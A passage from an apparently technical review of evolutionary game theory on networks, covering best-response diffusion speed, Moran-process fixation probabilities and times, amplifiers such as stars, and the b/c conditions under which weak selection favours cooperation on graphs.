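Adding a third choice that is never a best reply can have a similar effect. Weidenholzer gives an example, due to Kim and Wong, of a coordination game with a threshold of 0.6 in which the third choice hurts everyone who meets it. It lowers a defector's payoff twice as much as a cooperator's, and the player who makes it loses even more. If the damage is large enough, one player who makes this choice by mistake turns cooperation into everyone's best reply in a well-mixed population, which then moves from full defection to full cooperation. On a ring with one neighbour on each side,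 only that player's two neighbours switch. When the player stops, there are three cooperators in a row. The two at the ends each have one cooperating and one defecting neighbour, and half is below the threshold, so they return to defection. In a large population, the long-run result is therefore cooperation under well-mixed play but defection on the ring.

All of this assumes that players cannot choose whom they meet. In the models with several locations that Weidenholzer reviews, a player who faces defectors can move away instead of switching strategy. Players then leave the places where people defect, and the population can settle on the convention that gives everyone a higher payoff. If some players cannot move, both conventions can persist in different places.

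### Which networks are fast?

Ellison compared two extremes, a complete network and a ring. Montanari and Saberi (2010), in *The spread of innovations in social networks*, prove how long a new strategy takes to replace an old one on many other networks. In their model, players reconsider one at a time and nearly always choose the best reply. They measure the new strategy's advantage by h. If the new strategy is cooperation in a Stag Hunt, h = 1 − 2x*, so h is positive when cooperation is risk-dominant.

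When mistakes are rare, the time until everyone has switched is roughly e^(2βΓ), where β grows as mistakes become rarer and Γ depends on the network and on h. For any group of players who have already switched, we can calculate the number of links between the group and everyone else, minus h times the total number of neighbours that its members have. The links hinder the spread because members at the edge may switch back, and the subtracted term is the pull of the better strategy. Γ is the maximum this difference reaches as the group grows from nobody to everybody along the easiest route, taken for whichever part of the network is slowest to switch.

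On a four-neighbour grid, a square block with side s has s² members and 4s links to the outside, so the difference is 4s − 4hs². In the Stag Hunt with S = −0.6 and T = 0.2, h is 1/7. The difference is then 3.4 for a single cooperator, peaks at 6.9 for blocks with a side of three or four, and returns to zero for a 7 by 7 block. Once a block is about four players wide, it can easily grow further, whatever the size of the grid.

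Random networks have no such compact blocks. Any group of n players, up to half the population, has at least αn links to the outside, where α is positive and does not depend on the population size. If every player has k neighbours, the difference is at least (α − hk)n. When h is less than α/k, the obstacle keeps growing until about half the population has switched. Γ is then at least proportional to the number of players N, and doubling the population roughly squares this lower bound on the waiting time.

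| Network | Growth of Γ with the number of players N | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Grids and other networks with only short links | none, Γ stays bounded | any h above 0 |
| Grid plus some extra links, mostly short | at least like log N / log log N | h not too large |
| Grid plus extra links, many of them long | at least in proportion to N | h small enough |
| Random network, at least three neighbours each | at least in proportion to N | h small enough |
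| Scale-free network, at least two neighbours each | at least in proportion to N | h small enough |

In the two rows with extra links, the probability of a link between two players falls with their distance raised to a power r. Adoption changes from slow to fast as r rises past the number of dimensions of the grid. Montanari and Saberi also simulated such networks, with 1,000 players on a line and 2,500 on a square grid, each with three long links. The time to full adoption increased sharply as r fell and long links became more common. Mistakes were fairly frequent in these simulations, so the pattern does not depend on the theorem's assumption that mistakes are very rare.

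These results narrow Ellison's conclusion. If we count only neighbours, a random network in which everyone has three is as local as a ring, but a new strategy can spread through it as slowly as through a complete network. To spread quickly, the strategy needs a group of users who interact mostly with each other, and a network with many long links does not provide one.

Diseases behave in the opposite way, since one contact can be enough for infection and long links carry them to new places. Hubs also speed up epidemics but slow down best response. With x* at 0.43, a hub with 100 neighbours switches to cooperation only when at least 43 of them cooperate, while a player with four neighbours needs two.

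Later work has found bounds on the waiting time that do not depend on network structure. Kreindler and Young (2014), in *Rapid innovation diffusion in social networks*, derived such bounds for networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks* (2020) extends such a bound to networks of any size and degree distribution, and to several competing innovations.

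This is consistent with the slow cases in the table, which require a small advantage h and very rare mistakes. A large advantage removes the obstacle on any network. If x* is below 1/4 and nobody has more than four neighbours, one cooperating neighbour is enough to make cooperation the best reply. Two linked cooperators then keep each other cooperating, and cooperation spreads to everyone connected to them, directly or through others, on a grid or a random network. Structure matters most when the two strategies are nearly equally good.

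### A third strategy in Snowdrift

Networks can also change the final state under best response when players have more than two strategies. *Myopic Best Response as a Double-Edged Mechanism in Networked Social Dilemmas* (Takesue, 2026) adds an "individual solution" to Snowdrift, so each driver can shovel, wait, or pay for a private way home that works whatever the other driver does.

Let v be the value of getting home, and let the total effort of clearing the road be 2. Two shovellers get v − 1 each, a lone shoveller gets v − 2, and a driver who waits gets v if the other shovels and 0 otherwise. A driver who goes alone always gets v − w, where w is between 1 and 2. This is more than a lone shoveller gets but less than each driver gets when both shovel.

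Takesue simulated 10,000 players on a grid with four neighbours each. Players updated one at a time, usually choosing the best reply and rarely switching at random. Depending on v and w, the population ended with nearly everyone going alone, a mix of all three strategies, or only cooperators and defectors.

When everyone goes alone, a player has no reason to cooperate. For cooperation to survive, a player with just one cooperating neighbour must prefer to cooperate. If that player has four neighbours, the payoff is 4v − 7 for cooperating, v for defecting and 4v − 4w for going alone, so cooperating is best if v > 7/3 and w > 7/4. With k neighbours, the conditions are v > (2k − 1)/(k − 1) and w > (2k − 1)/k.

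| Neighbours | v must be above | w must be above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (ring) | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 (grid) | 2.33 | 1.75 |
| 8 (grid) | 2.14 | 1.875 |

Having few neighbours thus helps cooperation when players lose little by going alone, but cooperation then requires a larger benefit. At v = 2.5 and w = 1.8, the conditions predict cooperation on the four-neighbour grid, but not on the ring, where v is too low, or on the eight-neighbour grid, where w is too low. In this case, an intermediate number of neighbours is best for cooperation.

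In Takesue's simulations, the end state changed close to these values. The calculation is approximate because it ignores how the neighbours' strategies change over time. It does not work above v = 3 on the four-neighbour grid, where cooperation can survive at a lower w. It also fails for a well-mixed population, where it predicts no cooperation unless w is above 2, but cooperators appeared at lower values of w.

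Takesue also rewired links at random, with probabilities of 7.5% and 15%. Rewiring did not change the thresholds for two, four or eight neighbours. The point at which cooperation starts therefore seems to depend on the number of neighbours and not on how the links are arranged. In this case, a summary statistic, the number of neighbours, is enough to predict a change in the result.

The arrangement matters more for whether the individual solution disappears. On the four-neighbour grid, a player chooses the individual solution only if all four neighbours defect, since a single cooperating neighbour would make cooperation better. Each of those defectors may have three cooperating neighbours of its own. It then keeps defecting as long as 3v is more than 4v − 5, so when v is above 5 it switches to cooperating, and the player does too. With eight neighbours, the corresponding limit is 2.6. In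 Takesue's simulations, the individual solution almost vanished at both limits.

By the same reasoning, the individual solution should also vanish on the ring when v is above 3, but about a quarter of the players there kept using it even at high v. Cooperators on the ring stand in pairs between defectors. If one member of a pair switches to going alone by chance, the other has no cooperating neighbour left and goes alone too. On the grids, a cooperator usually has other cooperating neighbours, so one random switch is less likely to spread.

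## Can a network leave the chance of takeover unchanged and change only the time?

A network can change only the time to takeover if a player's fitness does not depend on its neighbours. A mutant with a fixed advantage has exactly the same chance of taking over a ring, a grid or a well-mixed population, but with 10,000 players takeover takes hundreds of times longer on the ring than in the well-mixed population. This equality holds for one particular update rule and generally fails when fitness comes from a game.

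### The Moran process

Moran introduced the underlying model in 1958. One of N individuals is a mutant with fitness r, and the others are residents with fitness 1. In each step, one individual reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces another individual chosen at random. Fitness does not depend on a game, so r stays constant.

If there are m mutants, the total fitness is F = rm + N − m. The number of mutants rises when a mutant's offspring replaces a resident, which has probability (rm/F) × (N − m)/(N − 1). It falls when a resident's offspring replaces a mutant, which has probability ((N − m)/F) × m/(N − 1). The first probability is r times the second, so whenever the number of mutants changes, it rises with probability r/(1 + r), whatever m is. For r = 1.1, that is 52.4%.

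In the general formula for the fixation probability, every ratio r_i then equals 1/r, and the sum simplifies to

ρ = (1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N).

With r = 1.1 and N = 100, a mutant's chance of takeover ρ is about 0.09, nine times the 0.01 chance of a neutral mutant (r = 1). With r = 0.9, the chance is about 3 in a million.

### Networks with the same chance

On a network, an offspring can replace only a neighbour of its parent. Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, define a player's temperature as the sum of the probabilities that each neighbour's offspring replaces that player. A neighbour with k links contributes 1/k if it picks among its neighbours at random. Every player on a regular network therefore has a temperature of 1. On a star with 99 leaves, the hub has a temperature of 99 and each leaf has a temperature of 1/99.

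By their isothermal theorem, a mutant's fixation probability equals the well-mixed value on every network in which all temperatures are equal, for any r and any starting position. The reason is easiest to see on a regular network. A mutant sends an offspring along a given link to a resident with probability r/(kF), and the resident sends one back with probability 1/(kF). So each link between the two types is r times as likely to add a mutant as to remove one, wherever the mutants are.

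Keller and Uğurlu (2024), in *Fixation probability in Moran-like Processes on graphs*, point out a gap in the original proof. The proof assumes that the next change in the number of mutants depends only on their current number, but on most networks the chance of a change also depends on where the mutants are. They close the gap with martingales, quantities whose expected value never changes. One is (1/r)^m, where m is the number of mutants. Gaining a mutant divides it by r and losing one multiplies it by r, but these changes cancel on average because of the probabilities of gains and losses. The quantity starts at 1/r and ends at either 1/r^N (takeover) or 1 (extinction), so 1/r = ρ/r^N + (1 − ρ). Solving for ρ gives the formula above.

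Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak state the theorem as an equivalence, but the converse fails if the probability only has to match for a randomly placed mutant. *Amplifiers for the Moran Process* (2015) contains a network of three players with unequal temperatures on which such a mutant still has the well-mixed chance. The converse holds if the probability has to match for every possible starting set of mutants.

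Population geneticists knew part of this much earlier. Maruyama found in 1970 that dividing a population into groups that exchange migrants leaves the fixation probability unchanged, and Slatkin reached a similar result in 1981. *Universality of Fixation Probabilities in Randomly Structured Populations* (Adlam and Nowak, 2014) shows that Maruyama's result is a special case of the isothermal theorem.

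Real networks rarely have exactly equal temperatures, so Adlam and Nowak also proved an approximate version. It uses the ratio of the rate at which offspring leave a group of players to the rate at which outsiders' offspring enter it. If this ratio is within ε of 1 for every group, the fixation probability is within ε of the well-mixed value. This is a weak guarantee for small advantages, since at r = 1.1 an ε of 0.1 allows anything from 0 to 0.19. They proved a sharper result for random networks whose links form independently with a fixed probability. In these networks, the gap between the fixation probability and the well-mixed value almost certainly shrinks about as fast as 1/√N, apart from logarithmic factors.

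The effect of hubs on the chance of takeover is less settled. In simulations by Lieberman and colleagues, scale-free networks of 100 players raised this chance for mildly advantageous mutants almost as much as a star does. Adlam and Nowak found no increase on scale-free networks, but their networks had one-way links, and they ran few simulations.

### The same changes at a different pace

On every network that the theorem covers, the number of mutants follows the same sequence of gains and losses on average. With r = 1.1 and N = 100, a successful takeover takes about 1,660 changes in that number. Networks differ in the time between these changes.

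On a ring, the mutants always form one unbroken row, so only the two mutants at its ends and the two residents next to them can change the number of mutants. For N = 100, the number changes about once in 50 steps. In a well-mixed population with equal numbers of mutants and residents, it changes about once in two steps.

Hathcock and Strogatz (2018), in *Fitness dependence of the fixation-time distribution for evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, derive the mean time for large N, counting only runs in which the mutant succeeds. The last three rows of the table come from summing the exact waiting times, because the formulas are inaccurate for small populations. A generation is N steps.

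| Mean time to takeover | Well-mixed | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1, in steps | N² | N³/6 |
| r above 1, in steps | N ln N × (r + 1)/(r − 1) | N² × (r + 1)/(2(r − 1)) |
| 100 players, r = 1 | 98 generations | 1,667 generations |
| 100 players, r = 1.1 | 55 generations | 830 generations |
| 10,000 players, r = 1.1 | 155 generations | 105,000 generations |

EvoLudo's *Moran graphs* places grids between these two and describes mutants there as a compact cluster with a frayed edge. For a 100 by 100 grid where each player has four neighbours, a rough upper estimate of the takeover time at r = 1.1 is 3,000 generations. This assumes that the cluster always has as few links to residents as possible. A frayed edge has more links, so takeover should be faster. Takeover is also faster on random regular networks than on grids with the same degree, because mutants can reach distant players in a few steps.

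According to EvoLudo, takeover times tend to rise with a network's diameter, the number of steps between its two most distant players. For 10,000 players, the diameter is 5,000 on the ring, 100 on the four-neighbour grid and 1 on the complete network. However, Hindersin and Traulsen (2014) show in *Counterintuitive properties of the fixation time in network-structured populations* that removing links can shorten the takeover, and that which starting position gives the fastest takeover can depend on the mutant's fitness.

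A larger advantage can also lengthen the takeover. On a star with three leaves, Brewster, Nowak and Tkadlec (2024), in *Fixation times on directed graphs*, found that a mutant starting on a leaf takes longer on average to take over as r rises from 1 to about 1.023. The small advantage lets some mutants take over that would otherwise have died out, and these slow takeovers raise the average time.

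### The star: a better chance and a longer wait

On a large star, the fixation probability of a randomly placed mutant is close to (1 − 1/r²)/(1 − 1/r^(2N)), as if its fitness were r² instead of r. At r = 1.1, this raises the probability from 0.09 to 0.17.

The square appears because leaves compete in two stages, each of which multiplies the odds of gaining a mutant leaf by r. In the first, leaves compete to place an offspring on the hub. The hub is replaced so often that, if m leaves are mutants, it holds a mutant a fraction rm/F of the time. In the second, the hub has to reproduce before a leaf changes, and a mutant hub reproduces r times as often as a resident one.

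Unequal temperatures can also remove the advantage. If players stand in a line and each offspring replaces the player to the right, nobody ever replaces the leftmost player. A mutant takes over only if it starts there, so its chance is 1/N regardless of its fitness.

A star makes takeover more likely but also slower. Its leaves change only when the hub reproduces, which happens about once in N steps, so the takeover time grows like N² log N, compared with N log N in a well-mixed population. In *Population structure determines the tradeoff between fixation probability and fixation time*, Tkadlec, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2019) calculated the probability and time of takeover for all 11,117 connected networks of eight players at r = 1.1. The star had the highest probability, the complete network had the shortest time, and the other networks lay in between. They also prove that, in large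 populations, if a network raises the probability of takeover, the time until takeover or extinction cannot grow more slowly than in a well-mixed population.

Most of the delay is avoidable, however. Tkadlec and colleagues linked every member of a large group to every member of a smaller one, for example 10,000 players to 100, with no links inside either group. With N players in the large group and N^(1−α) in the small one, the probability of takeover approaches the star's, and the time it takes grows like N^(1+α) log N. With a small α, takeover is nearly as fast as in a well-mixed population, provided the population is large enough.

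Whether a higher chance of takeover is worth a slower takeover depends on how often mutants appear. In a well-mixed population of 100 with r = 1.1, the wait for a mutant that will succeed is about 0.11/μ generations, where μ is the mutation rate, and the takeover then lasts 55 generations. If μ is one in a million, the wait is 110,000 generations, so doubling the chance of success matters far more than a slower takeover. If μ is 1%, the wait is only 11 generations, which is shorter than the takeover. Tkadlec and colleagues found that evolution is faster on the star when μ is below about 3 in a million, and faster on the complete network when μ is above 1 in 1,000.

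The star's advantage also depends on where mutants start. If mutants arise during reproduction on a 100-player star, 99% of them land on the hub, where a leaf's offspring soon replaces them. When Tkadlec and colleagues placed mutants this way, the complete network had the highest chance of takeover and the shortest takeover time of all eight-player networks.

### A different update rule

Kaveh, Komarova and Kohandel (2015) prove in *The duality of spatial death–birth and birth–death processes* that when death comes before reproduction (the death-birth rule), the theorem holds only for mutants that differ from residents in how often they die. It fails for mutants that differ in how well they reproduce.

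A lone mutant on a ring illustrates the failure. When one of its two neighbours dies, the mutant competes with a single resident for the place and wins with probability r/(1 + r). It gains a place 2r/(1 + r) times as often as it dies, and this ratio is 1.05 for r = 1.1. In a well-mixed population of 100, the mutant competes with 98 residents for every vacancy, and the ratio is 1.10. The fixation probability at r = 1.1 is 0.087 on the ring and 0.090 in the well-mixed population. At r = 10, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.89.

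The difference vanishes as r approaches 1. *Transient amplifiers of selection and reducers of fixation for death-Birth updating* (2019) proves that, to first order in the mutant's advantage, all networks with equal temperatures give the same chance of takeover as the well-mixed population. If the mutant has no advantage, the order of birth and death also stops mattering. According to *The Mixed Birth-death/death-Birth Moran Process* (2025), a group of mutants with no advantage on a regular network takes over with a probability equal to its share of the population, whatever the mixture of Birth-death and death-Birth updating.

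### When fitness comes from a game

In a game, a cooperator's fitness depends on its neighbours, so its relative fitness is not a constant r. Lieberman and colleagues show how much this matters on a one-way ring, where each offspring replaces the player ahead of its parent. Every position on the ring has the same temperature, so a mutant with constant fitness would have the same chance of takeover as in a well-mixed population.

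Cooperators on this ring form an unbroken row. The row grows when the cooperator at the front reproduces and shrinks when the defector just behind the row does. Let T = 1.5, S = −0.5, and fitness be 1 plus 0.1 times the payoff.

- If everyone plays with the player ahead, the front cooperator meets a defector and has fitness 0.95. The defector behind the row meets a cooperator and has fitness 1.15. In a population of 100, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over is about one in a billion.
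- If everyone plays with the player behind, the front cooperator meets another cooperator and has fitness 1.1, while the defector behind the row meets a defector and has fitness 1. The chance is then about 0.08, slightly below 0.09 because a lone cooperator has no cooperator behind it.

The two cases use the same network and game and differ only in the choice of opponent. On networks with two-way links, the chance of takeover under weak selection depends on the update rule as well as the links.

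The update rule also affects how long a successful strategy takes to spread through the whole network. *Evolutionary games on cycles with strong selection* (2017) simulated a Snowdrift game on a ring. Takeovers took 10.3 steps on average when reproduction came first and 263.2 steps under the death-birth rule. Without selection, the expected time is 165 steps, which corresponds to a ring of ten players. Taking over ten places requires at least nine replacements, so there were almost no setbacks when reproduction came first. As the number of players N increases, the time grows in proportion to N when reproduction comes first, but in proportion to N³ under the death-birth rule, as it does without selection.

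Selection can shorten takeovers in a well-mixed population too. *The mechanics of stochastic slowdown in evolutionary games* (2012) gives an example with 30 players, in which each strategy does better while rare. Without selection, a takeover lasts 870 steps. Moderate selection makes it faster, probably because a rare strategy quickly becomes common. Under strong selection, a takeover becomes far longer because selection keeps returning the population to a mix of the two strategies.

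### How long does a mixture last?

In a finite population playing the Snowdrift game, a mixture of strategies eventually gives way to a single strategy, as long as there is no mutation and players sometimes copy lower scorers. According to *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, the time this takes under a noisy copying rule can become arbitrarily long as selection strengthens.

Rules without such errors can preserve a mixture of cooperators and defectors forever. Under unconditional imitation, isolated 3 by 3 blocks of cooperators never disappear when T is between 5/3 and 2. Under the replicator rule, a well-mixed Snowdrift population that updates one player at a time stays near x*, because only defectors switch when the fraction of cooperators is below x* and only cooperators switch when it is above.

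With errors, the mixture's lifetime depends on the population size and on how strongly payoffs affect fitness. In the Snowdrift game with S = 0.5 and T = 1.5 under the Moran process, the population loses a strategy only if it drifts from 50% cooperators to 0% or 100% against selection. If fitness is 1 plus the average payoff, every additional 100 players multiply the expected lifetime by about 400, so for 1,000 players the factor is about 10^26. If fitness is 1 plus only a tenth of the payoff, 100 additional players multiply the lifetime by about 3, so a population of 100 loses its mixture fairly soon.

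A few players who always cooperate can end this exponential growth. *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots* (2013) adds such players to a well-mixed Snowdrift game. With enough of them, the time to full cooperation grows only like N ln N, but with too few it grows like √N × e^(γN), where γ is a positive constant.

The network can also determine whether a mixture lasts. On the ring, Snowdrift takeover times grow like N or N³, so the mixture does not last exponentially long. On some networks with one-way links, a mixture can last exponentially long even without a game. Brewster and colleagues built one with four columns of players, in which mutants have to spread up a column while residents in the next column keep replacing them. When mutants with r = 1.1 start on half of the network, the time to takeover grows exponentially with N, but at r = 100 it does not. On networks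 with only two-way links, the takeover time for a mutant with a constant advantage never grows exponentially. In the slowest known example, according to *Colonization times in Moran process on graphs*, takeover takes about N³ steps.

A reported cooperation level therefore applies only to a particular period of observation. The period has to be long enough for the initial clusters to grow or disappear, and short compared with how long any mixture lasts. Hauert ran simulations for only 48 rounds so that the grid's limited size would not affect the results, but this was too short to meet the first condition. Roca and colleagues reply that clusters in a Stag Hunt near the threshold may need a long time to fill the grid, and that the final state cannot appear before they have grown all the way round it. If a defector at the edge of a cluster has a 4% chance of switching in each round, the edge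 advances by at most about two rows in 48 rounds.

Roca and colleagues recommend testing for size effects by enlarging the population, because shorter runs only add new errors. In well-mixed Snowdrift, a larger population also makes the second condition easier to meet, because the time the mixture lasts grows much faster with N than the time needed to reach it.

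## Which feature of a network decides whether weak selection favours cooperation?

If players follow the death-birth rule on a large regular network, the number of neighbours decides whether weak selection favours cooperation. On networks where some players have more neighbours than others, the outcome depends on how far back two players' strategies share a common source. Weak selection can favour cooperation on one network but not on another with the same size, mean degree and clustering. If reproduction comes before death, weak selection does not favour cooperation on any regular network.

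### One more cooperating neighbour

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, studied the donation game under the death-birth rule, with payoffs summed over all neighbours. They found that weak selection favours cooperation when b/c is greater than k, the number of neighbours. They count cooperation as favoured when a lone cooperator's chance of taking over is above 1/N and a lone defector's is below 1/N.

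The rule comes from pair approximation, which tracks how often cooperators and defectors are neighbours but ignores any larger pattern. Under weak selection, the fraction of cooperators in the population changes slowly, because payoffs barely affect who reproduces. Clusters form much faster, because offspring settle next to their parents whatever the payoffs are. We can therefore calculate the clustering as if the game had no effect.

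Let q_C be the probability that a neighbour of a cooperator cooperates, and q_D the same probability for a neighbour of a defector.

- Suppose a defector dies and a neighbouring cooperator's offspring takes its place. The newcomer has one cooperating neighbour for certain, its parent, and each of the other k − 1 neighbours cooperates with probability q_D. The population gains 1 + (k − 1)q_D links between cooperators on average.
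- Suppose a cooperator dies and a neighbouring defector's offspring takes its place. One neighbour certainly defects, and each of the others cooperates with probability q_C. The population loses (k − 1)q_C links between cooperators.

Without selection, the two events are equally common, so gains and losses balance when (k − 1)q_C = (k − 1)q_D + 1. A cooperator therefore has on average one more cooperating neighbour than a defector has, counting k − 1 neighbours of each.

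When a player dies, a cooperator and a defector next to the vacancy compete for it. Both received the same benefit from the dead player, so any difference in the benefits they received comes from their other neighbours. The cooperator receives one extra b but loses c for each of its k neighbours, so it has the higher payoff if b > ck.

For example, if players have four neighbours and half the population cooperates, q_C is 2/3 and q_D is 1/3. On average, a cooperator has two cooperators among its three other neighbours, and a defector has one. With b = 5 and c = 1, the cooperator earns 10 − 4 = 6 and the defector earns 5. With b = 3, the cooperator earns 2 and the defector earns 3.

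Ohtsuki and colleagues compare the rule with Hamilton's rule, which says that selection favours helping relatives if b/c exceeds 1/r, where r is their relatedness. The fewer neighbours players have, the more likely it is that a neighbour's strategy has the same origin as their own.

### Birth first, then death

When birth comes first, as in the Moran process, a cooperator competes with a defector it is linked to. The cooperator still has one more cooperator than the defector among its other neighbours, but the defector also has the cooperator as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same benefit, and only the cooperator bears a cost. In the example with b = 5, each has two cooperating neighbours, so the cooperator earns 6 and the defector 10. Raising b helps both equally, so no b/c ratio is high enough for weak selection to favour cooperation.

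Ohtsuki and colleagues also considered an imitation rule, under which a random player keeps its own strategy or copies a neighbour's with probability proportional to fitness. Under this rule, b/c must exceed k + 2. On a large ring, where k = 2, the threshold is therefore 4 under the imitation rule and 2 under the death-birth rule. There is no threshold under the birth-death rule.

In *Consolidating Birth-Death and Death-Birth Processes in Structured Populations*, Zukewich, Kurella and colleagues (2013) object that the order of births and deaths should not matter so much, since real populations do not alternate strictly between them. They propose a mixture of the two rules. On a large regular network, the effects of the two rules add. If death comes first in a fraction m of updates, a cooperator's average advantage is m(b − ck) − (1 − m)ck = mb − ck, so b/c has to exceed k/m. With four neighbours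 and an even mixture, the threshold is 8. Selection can therefore favour cooperation unless birth always comes first, but the threshold is very high when death rarely comes first.

### Tracing strategies back to their source

Pair approximation assumes that everyone has the same number of neighbours, that the population is much larger than that number, and that the network has no loops. *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure* (Allen, Lippner and colleagues, 2016) drops these assumptions and gives an exact condition for weak selection to favour cooperation on any network. In its model, players average their payoffs over their neighbours.

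Under the death-birth rule, each player inherited its strategy from a neighbour, which inherited it from one of its own neighbours, and so on. Traced back in time, this line of ancestors is a random walk on the network. The lines of two players stay separate until they meet at the players' most recent common ancestor.

The coalescence time τ of two players is the expected number of steps until their ancestral lines meet, if one of the two lines, picked at random, moves in each step. Allen and colleagues prove that τ is also the expected time the two players spend with different strategies, from when a single mutant appears in a random place until one strategy has taken over. Two players with a short coalescence time therefore usually have the same strategy.

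Each pair of players has a linear equation for its meeting time. Take four players in a row, A–B–C–D, and start with the lines of A and B. At each step, one of the two lines moves, each with probability 1/2. A's line can only move to B, where it meets B's line. B's line moves to A half the time, where they also meet, and otherwise to C. The lines therefore fail to meet in the next step with probability 1/4, leaving them at A and C, so τ(AB) = 1 + τ(AC)/4. Solving all the equations gives 15/7 for A and B, 23/7 for B and C, 32/7 for A and C, and 39/7 for A and D.

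Let t_n be the average coalescence time between the two ends of a random walk of n steps, where the walk is more likely to start at a player with many neighbours, in proportion to their number. The exact condition is

b(t₃ − t₁) > c·t₂.

It comes from comparing a cooperator with a player two steps away. The two compete whenever the player between them dies. Let W be the time until one strategy has taken over.

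| | Cooperator | Player two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Pays c | all the time: W | while it also cooperates: W − t₂ |
| Receives b | while its neighbour cooperates: W − t₁ | while its own neighbour cooperates: W − t₃ |

The last entry contains t₃ because a neighbour of the competitor is three steps from the cooperator. The cooperator does better if b(W − t₁) − cW > b(W − t₃) − c(W − t₂). W cancels, which leaves b(t₃ − t₁) > c·t₂. The left side is the extra benefit the cooperator gets because its neighbours share its strategy more often than players three steps away do. The right side is the extra cost of cooperating while the competitor defects.

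If t₃ is greater than t₁, the critical ratio is b* = t₂/(t₃ − t₁). For the line of four, t₁ is 53/21, t₂ is 32/21 and t₃ is 61/21, so b* is 32/8 = 4. The mean degree is only 1.5, so the simple rule would be far off. Of the six connected networks of four players, the line is the only one on which a high enough b/c makes weak selection favour cooperation.

### When everyone has the same number of neighbours

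On a regular network, the three times can be worked out without solving the equations. Two lines that start at neighbouring players are in different places, and after one move they are two steps apart, so t₁ = 1 + t₂. A walk of two steps, however, ends where it began with probability 1/k, and then the lines have already met. If two lines in the same place were to separate again, they would need N steps on average to meet again. In the long run they are equally likely to be in any of the N² combinations of places, and in N of these they are together. Correcting for walks that return gives t₃ = t₂ − 1 + N/k, and the same reasoning from t₀ = 0 gives t₁ = N − 1. The critical ratio is therefore

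b* = (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

With 100 players, b* is 4.26 for four neighbours and 9.33 for eight. With 10,000 players, the values are 4.00 and 8.01, close to the rule of Ohtsuki and colleagues that b* equals the number of neighbours.

They ran a million simulations for each setting, with 100 or 500 players on rings, grids, random regular networks, random networks and scale-free networks, and found that b/c had to be somewhat above k, especially for k = 10 on the smaller networks. The formula also explains this discrepancy, since for a regular network with k = 10 it gives an exact threshold of 12.25 with 100 players and 10.4 with 500.

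Clustering has no effect on b*. The network affects b* only through the chance that a walk returns to its start after two steps, which is 1/k with or without triangles. Triangles allow a return after three steps, but this would first affect t₄, which the condition does not contain. A grid and a random regular network with eight neighbours per player therefore have the same b*, although their cooperation levels differed greatly under unconditional imitation.

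Under weak selection, a favourable network only slightly improves a lone cooperator's chance of taking over the population, which is about 1/N + (δ/2N)[b(t₃ − t₁) − c·t₂]. With 100 players, four neighbours each, b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.01, this chance is 1.085%, compared with 1% without selection. Selection favours cooperation in this case, but a lone cooperator still dies out almost 99 times in 100.

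When b* is negative, as on a complete network of 100 players (b* = −99), selection can favour spite, in which players lower their own payoff to harm others.

### Who returns the favour?

If a player picks one of its neighbours at random and that neighbour does the same, the chance that the neighbour picks the original player is 1/k. Allen and colleagues show that this chance also matters on networks with unequal degrees or links of unequal strength. In a large population, b* approaches 1/p, where p is a weighted average of this chance over all players, as long as no player has too large a share of all the links relative to its own chance.

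A few strong ties can therefore outweigh many weak ones. Suppose N = 100 players all meet each other, but each meets one partner w times as often as anyone else. Then b* = (N + w − 2)²/((w − 2)² − N), which is positive only if w is above 12. At w = 100, each player has about half of its interactions with its partner, and b* is about 4.1.

The formula for regular networks also applies to equal groups with very rare contact between them, with k equal to the number of other members in a player's group. For 100 players, b* is 2,401 with two groups, 10.8 with ten groups and 4.26 with twenty. With fifty pairs it approaches 1, so weak selection favours any cooperation that produces a net benefit.

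Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, found a similar simplification for all networks in which every player has the same total weight of links. A single number, the effective degree, captures the whole effect of structure on these networks by measuring how many neighbours a player effectively has.

### One star or two

Stars break the simple rule, because a single hub takes part in every interaction. The table compares networks of 100 players.

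| Network | Mean degree | t₁ | t₂ | t₃ | b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 99 | 98 | 147 | 2.04 |
| One star with 99 leaves | 1.98 | 2.96 | 1.96 | 2.96 | none |
| Two stars with 49 leaves each, hubs linked | 1.98 | 5.78 | 4.78 | 7.66 | 2.54 |
| Regular, four neighbours | 4 | 99 | 98 | 122 | 4.26 |
| Regular, eight neighbours | 8 | 99 | 98 | 109.5 | 9.33 |

The single star and the joined stars both have 99 links and no triangles, so they have the same mean degree and a clustering coefficient of zero. Yet cooperation can succeed on the joined stars and never on the single star.

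On a star, a random walk alternates between the hub and the leaves. After one step or three, a walk that began at the hub is at a random leaf, and a walk that began at a leaf is at the hub. So t₃ equals t₁, and the benefit term vanishes for any b. In terms of payoffs, the leaves compete to replace the hub when it dies. They all received the same amount from the hub, but the cooperating leaves also paid c, so they are less likely to win. When a leaf dies, the hub's offspring replaces it without competition.

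When two hubs are linked, their stars compete. Suppose one star consists of cooperators and the other of defectors. If the defecting hub dies, its leaves have earned nothing, while the cooperating hub has earned almost b − c. If the cooperating hub dies, its leaves have each earned b − c, while the defecting hub has earned a small share of b, because only one of its 50 neighbours cooperates. Both events favour cooperators, which compensates for their losses inside each star.

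The threshold of 5/2, which Fotouhi and colleagues also report for joined stars, is the limit for stars with many leaves. It rises to 2.54 with 49 leaves each, and to 4 with one leaf each, when the network is a line of four players. The threshold also depends on where the link goes. For large stars, b* is 5/2 if the link joins the two hubs, 14/5 if it joins two leaves and 3 if it joins a leaf to a hub.

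Adding links between the leaves of a single star helps less. If the leaves are linked in pairs, so that each pair forms a triangle with the hub, b* approaches 8 as the star grows. If they are linked in a ring around the hub, b* approaches about 7.7.

b* can even be lower than the mean degree. If m large stars are joined by linking every pair of hubs, b* is (3m − 1)/(2m − 2). This is 1.61 for ten stars and approaches 3/2 as the number of stars grows, while the mean degree is about 2.

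These results are for a cooperator that starts at a random node, but its chance of taking over depends heavily on which node that is. Without selection, a mutant's chance of taking over under the death-birth rule is proportional to the degree of its starting node. On the star with 99 leaves, the chance is 1/2 for a mutant at the hub and 1/198 for one on a leaf.

### Do all the degrees together suffice?

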